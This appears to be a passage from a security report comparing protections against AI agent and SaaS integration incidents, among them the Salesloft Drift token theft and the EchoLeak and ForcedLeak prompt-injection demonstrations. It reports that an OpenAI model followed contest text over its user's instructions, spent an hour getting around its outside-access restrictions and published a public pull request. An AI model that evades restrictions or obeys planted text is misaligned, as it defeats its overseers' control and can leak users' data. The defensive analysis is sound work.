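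Nobody can make stolen data confidential again, but Cloudflare could make some of it useless. It searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare access tokens that customers had pasted into support cases, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens. The attackers still have the customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Sophos (2025) was less exposed because it used the Drift chatbot without linking it directly to Salesforce. Trend Micro notes that SpyCloud was breached even though it was a former Salesloft customer, and concludes that nobody had properly deactivated its token. Deleting unused connections every quarter might have prevented that loss, whatever other protections the company had.

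Salesloft was also slow to give customers the facts they needed. On August 20, it asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, didn't tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer could have reconnected Drift without searching its logs.

A similar theft began in late October, when attackers used tokens stolen from Gainsight, another product that connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that Okta was also a Gainsight customer and that the same restrictions protected it again.

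### A public post against instructions

In the remaining case, an agent publicly disclosed results it had been told to post only to Slack, a workplace chat application. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI was testing it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions asked participants to post on GitHub. The model followed these instructions instead of OpenAI's, spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, and opened a public pull request.

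Those contest instructions resembled a prompt injection in their effect, although no attacker planted them, because text in the model's working material overrode what its user had said. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which fits Yue's explanation of her case.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from another company's agent, which found the request and built on it. The loss was small because the request contained only a training technique. Closing it would have been no more effective if it had contained a customer list.

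In this case, GitHub's protection stopped anyone from changing the contest's code without approval. But a pull request in a public project is visible as soon as someone opens it, so requiring approval doesn't keep the information in it private. OpenAI also couldn't set the rules for somebody else's project, so any useful check had to be on OpenAI's side.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model may have behaved differently in the replays. Such a monitor would at least have had plenty of time to act during an hour of attempts to get around a restriction,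 although this too is an inference.

### Injected instructions in two demonstrations

None of the five cases involved text planted by an attacker. The two best-known examples of such attacks are researchers' demonstrations on embedded agents. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

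In September 2025, the security firm Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce Agentforce. Text submitted through a public web form could make an agent send customer records to an outside address. Salesforce responded by limiting its agents to a list of trusted addresses. This fixed rule works even if the model follows the planted text.

These demonstrations show that the flaws were real, but not that anyone lost data through them. Both agents are embedded, so a customer's own gateway would probably have received none of their traffic, and the customer had to wait for the flaws to be fixed.

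### The cases against the five protections

In the table, entries marked "reported" come from a first-hand account or news report. Every other entry is an inference. The second column separates hosting services from SaaS applications.

| Case | Type of service | Check in the application | Security service or hook | Gateway | Logs and revocation | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Hosting and database | Yes, by keeping the agent out of the live database | Yes, with a hold on database deletions | Only if database commands passed through it | Unlikely | Worked (reported) |
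| OpenClaw | SaaS (email) | Yes, with read-only access | Yes, with a hold on deletions | Yes, if the agent's mail requests passed through it | Too slow: Yue saw the deletions but couldn't stop them at once (reported) | Unknown |
| PocketOS | Hosting and database | Yes, with a narrower token or a confirmation | Only with a rule that recognized the command | No | No, the deletion took nine seconds | Worked, after a delay (reported) |
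| Salesloft Drift | SaaS (customer records) | Yes, Okta's address restriction blocked the token (reported) | No | Only if Salesforce refused all other connections | Probably, given days of warning | No |
| OpenAI's model | SaaS (public code project) | No, the project belonged to someone else | Possibly, with a monitor of the whole session | Unlikely, since the model got around network restrictions | Possibly, with an hour of warning | Failed (reported) |

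Checks in the application do best in this table, but they look better in hindsight, because it is easy to describe a rule that would have stopped a loss once the loss is public. The more convincing entries are protections a careful administrator might have chosen before the incident, such as read-only access for an agent that only makes suggestions, or a list of allowed addresses for a chatbot that always connects from the same place. A hook that looks for Railway's deletion request is much harder to think of in advance.

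The table also omits the drawbacks each protection would have had on days without incidents. None of the accounts records how often a hold on deletions would have interrupted useful work.

### Published and unpublished incidents

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such cases are. Lemkin, Yue and Crane posted about their losses on X, where their stories spread widely. Yue's story also attracted reporters because of her job in AI safety. Cloudflare needed to warn its customers, and OpenAI chose to publish its case. The forum thread about the other deleted Railway volume describes much the same technical failure as Crane's, but it remained a support request.

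The Drift attack gives a rough measure of how much goes unreported. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact, about 3 percent of the 700 that Google considered potentially affected. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others may have confirmed later or told only their own customers. Still, anyone counting only that month's public statements would have badly underestimated the attack.

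The sample is also skewed toward harm that is easy to notice. People notice a missing database within minutes but may never notice a few hundred wrong phone numbers in a customer database. None of the five cases resembles the running example, in which an agent deletes customer records with its user's full permission. Such mistakes may be rare, or companies may restore the records and tell nobody. The 290 reports of mishandled files mentioned earlier are a larger sample, but they too include only what people noticed and reported.

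Successful protection is publicized even less often. Okta described its blocked token because customers were asking whether Okta had been breached. A gateway that blocks a bad deletion normally produces only a log entry. Published incidents can therefore show that a kind of failure happens and which checks it would bypass, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens or what share of harmful actions each protection stops.

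A company can find some of its own unpublished cases by searching for records that agents deleted and people later restored.
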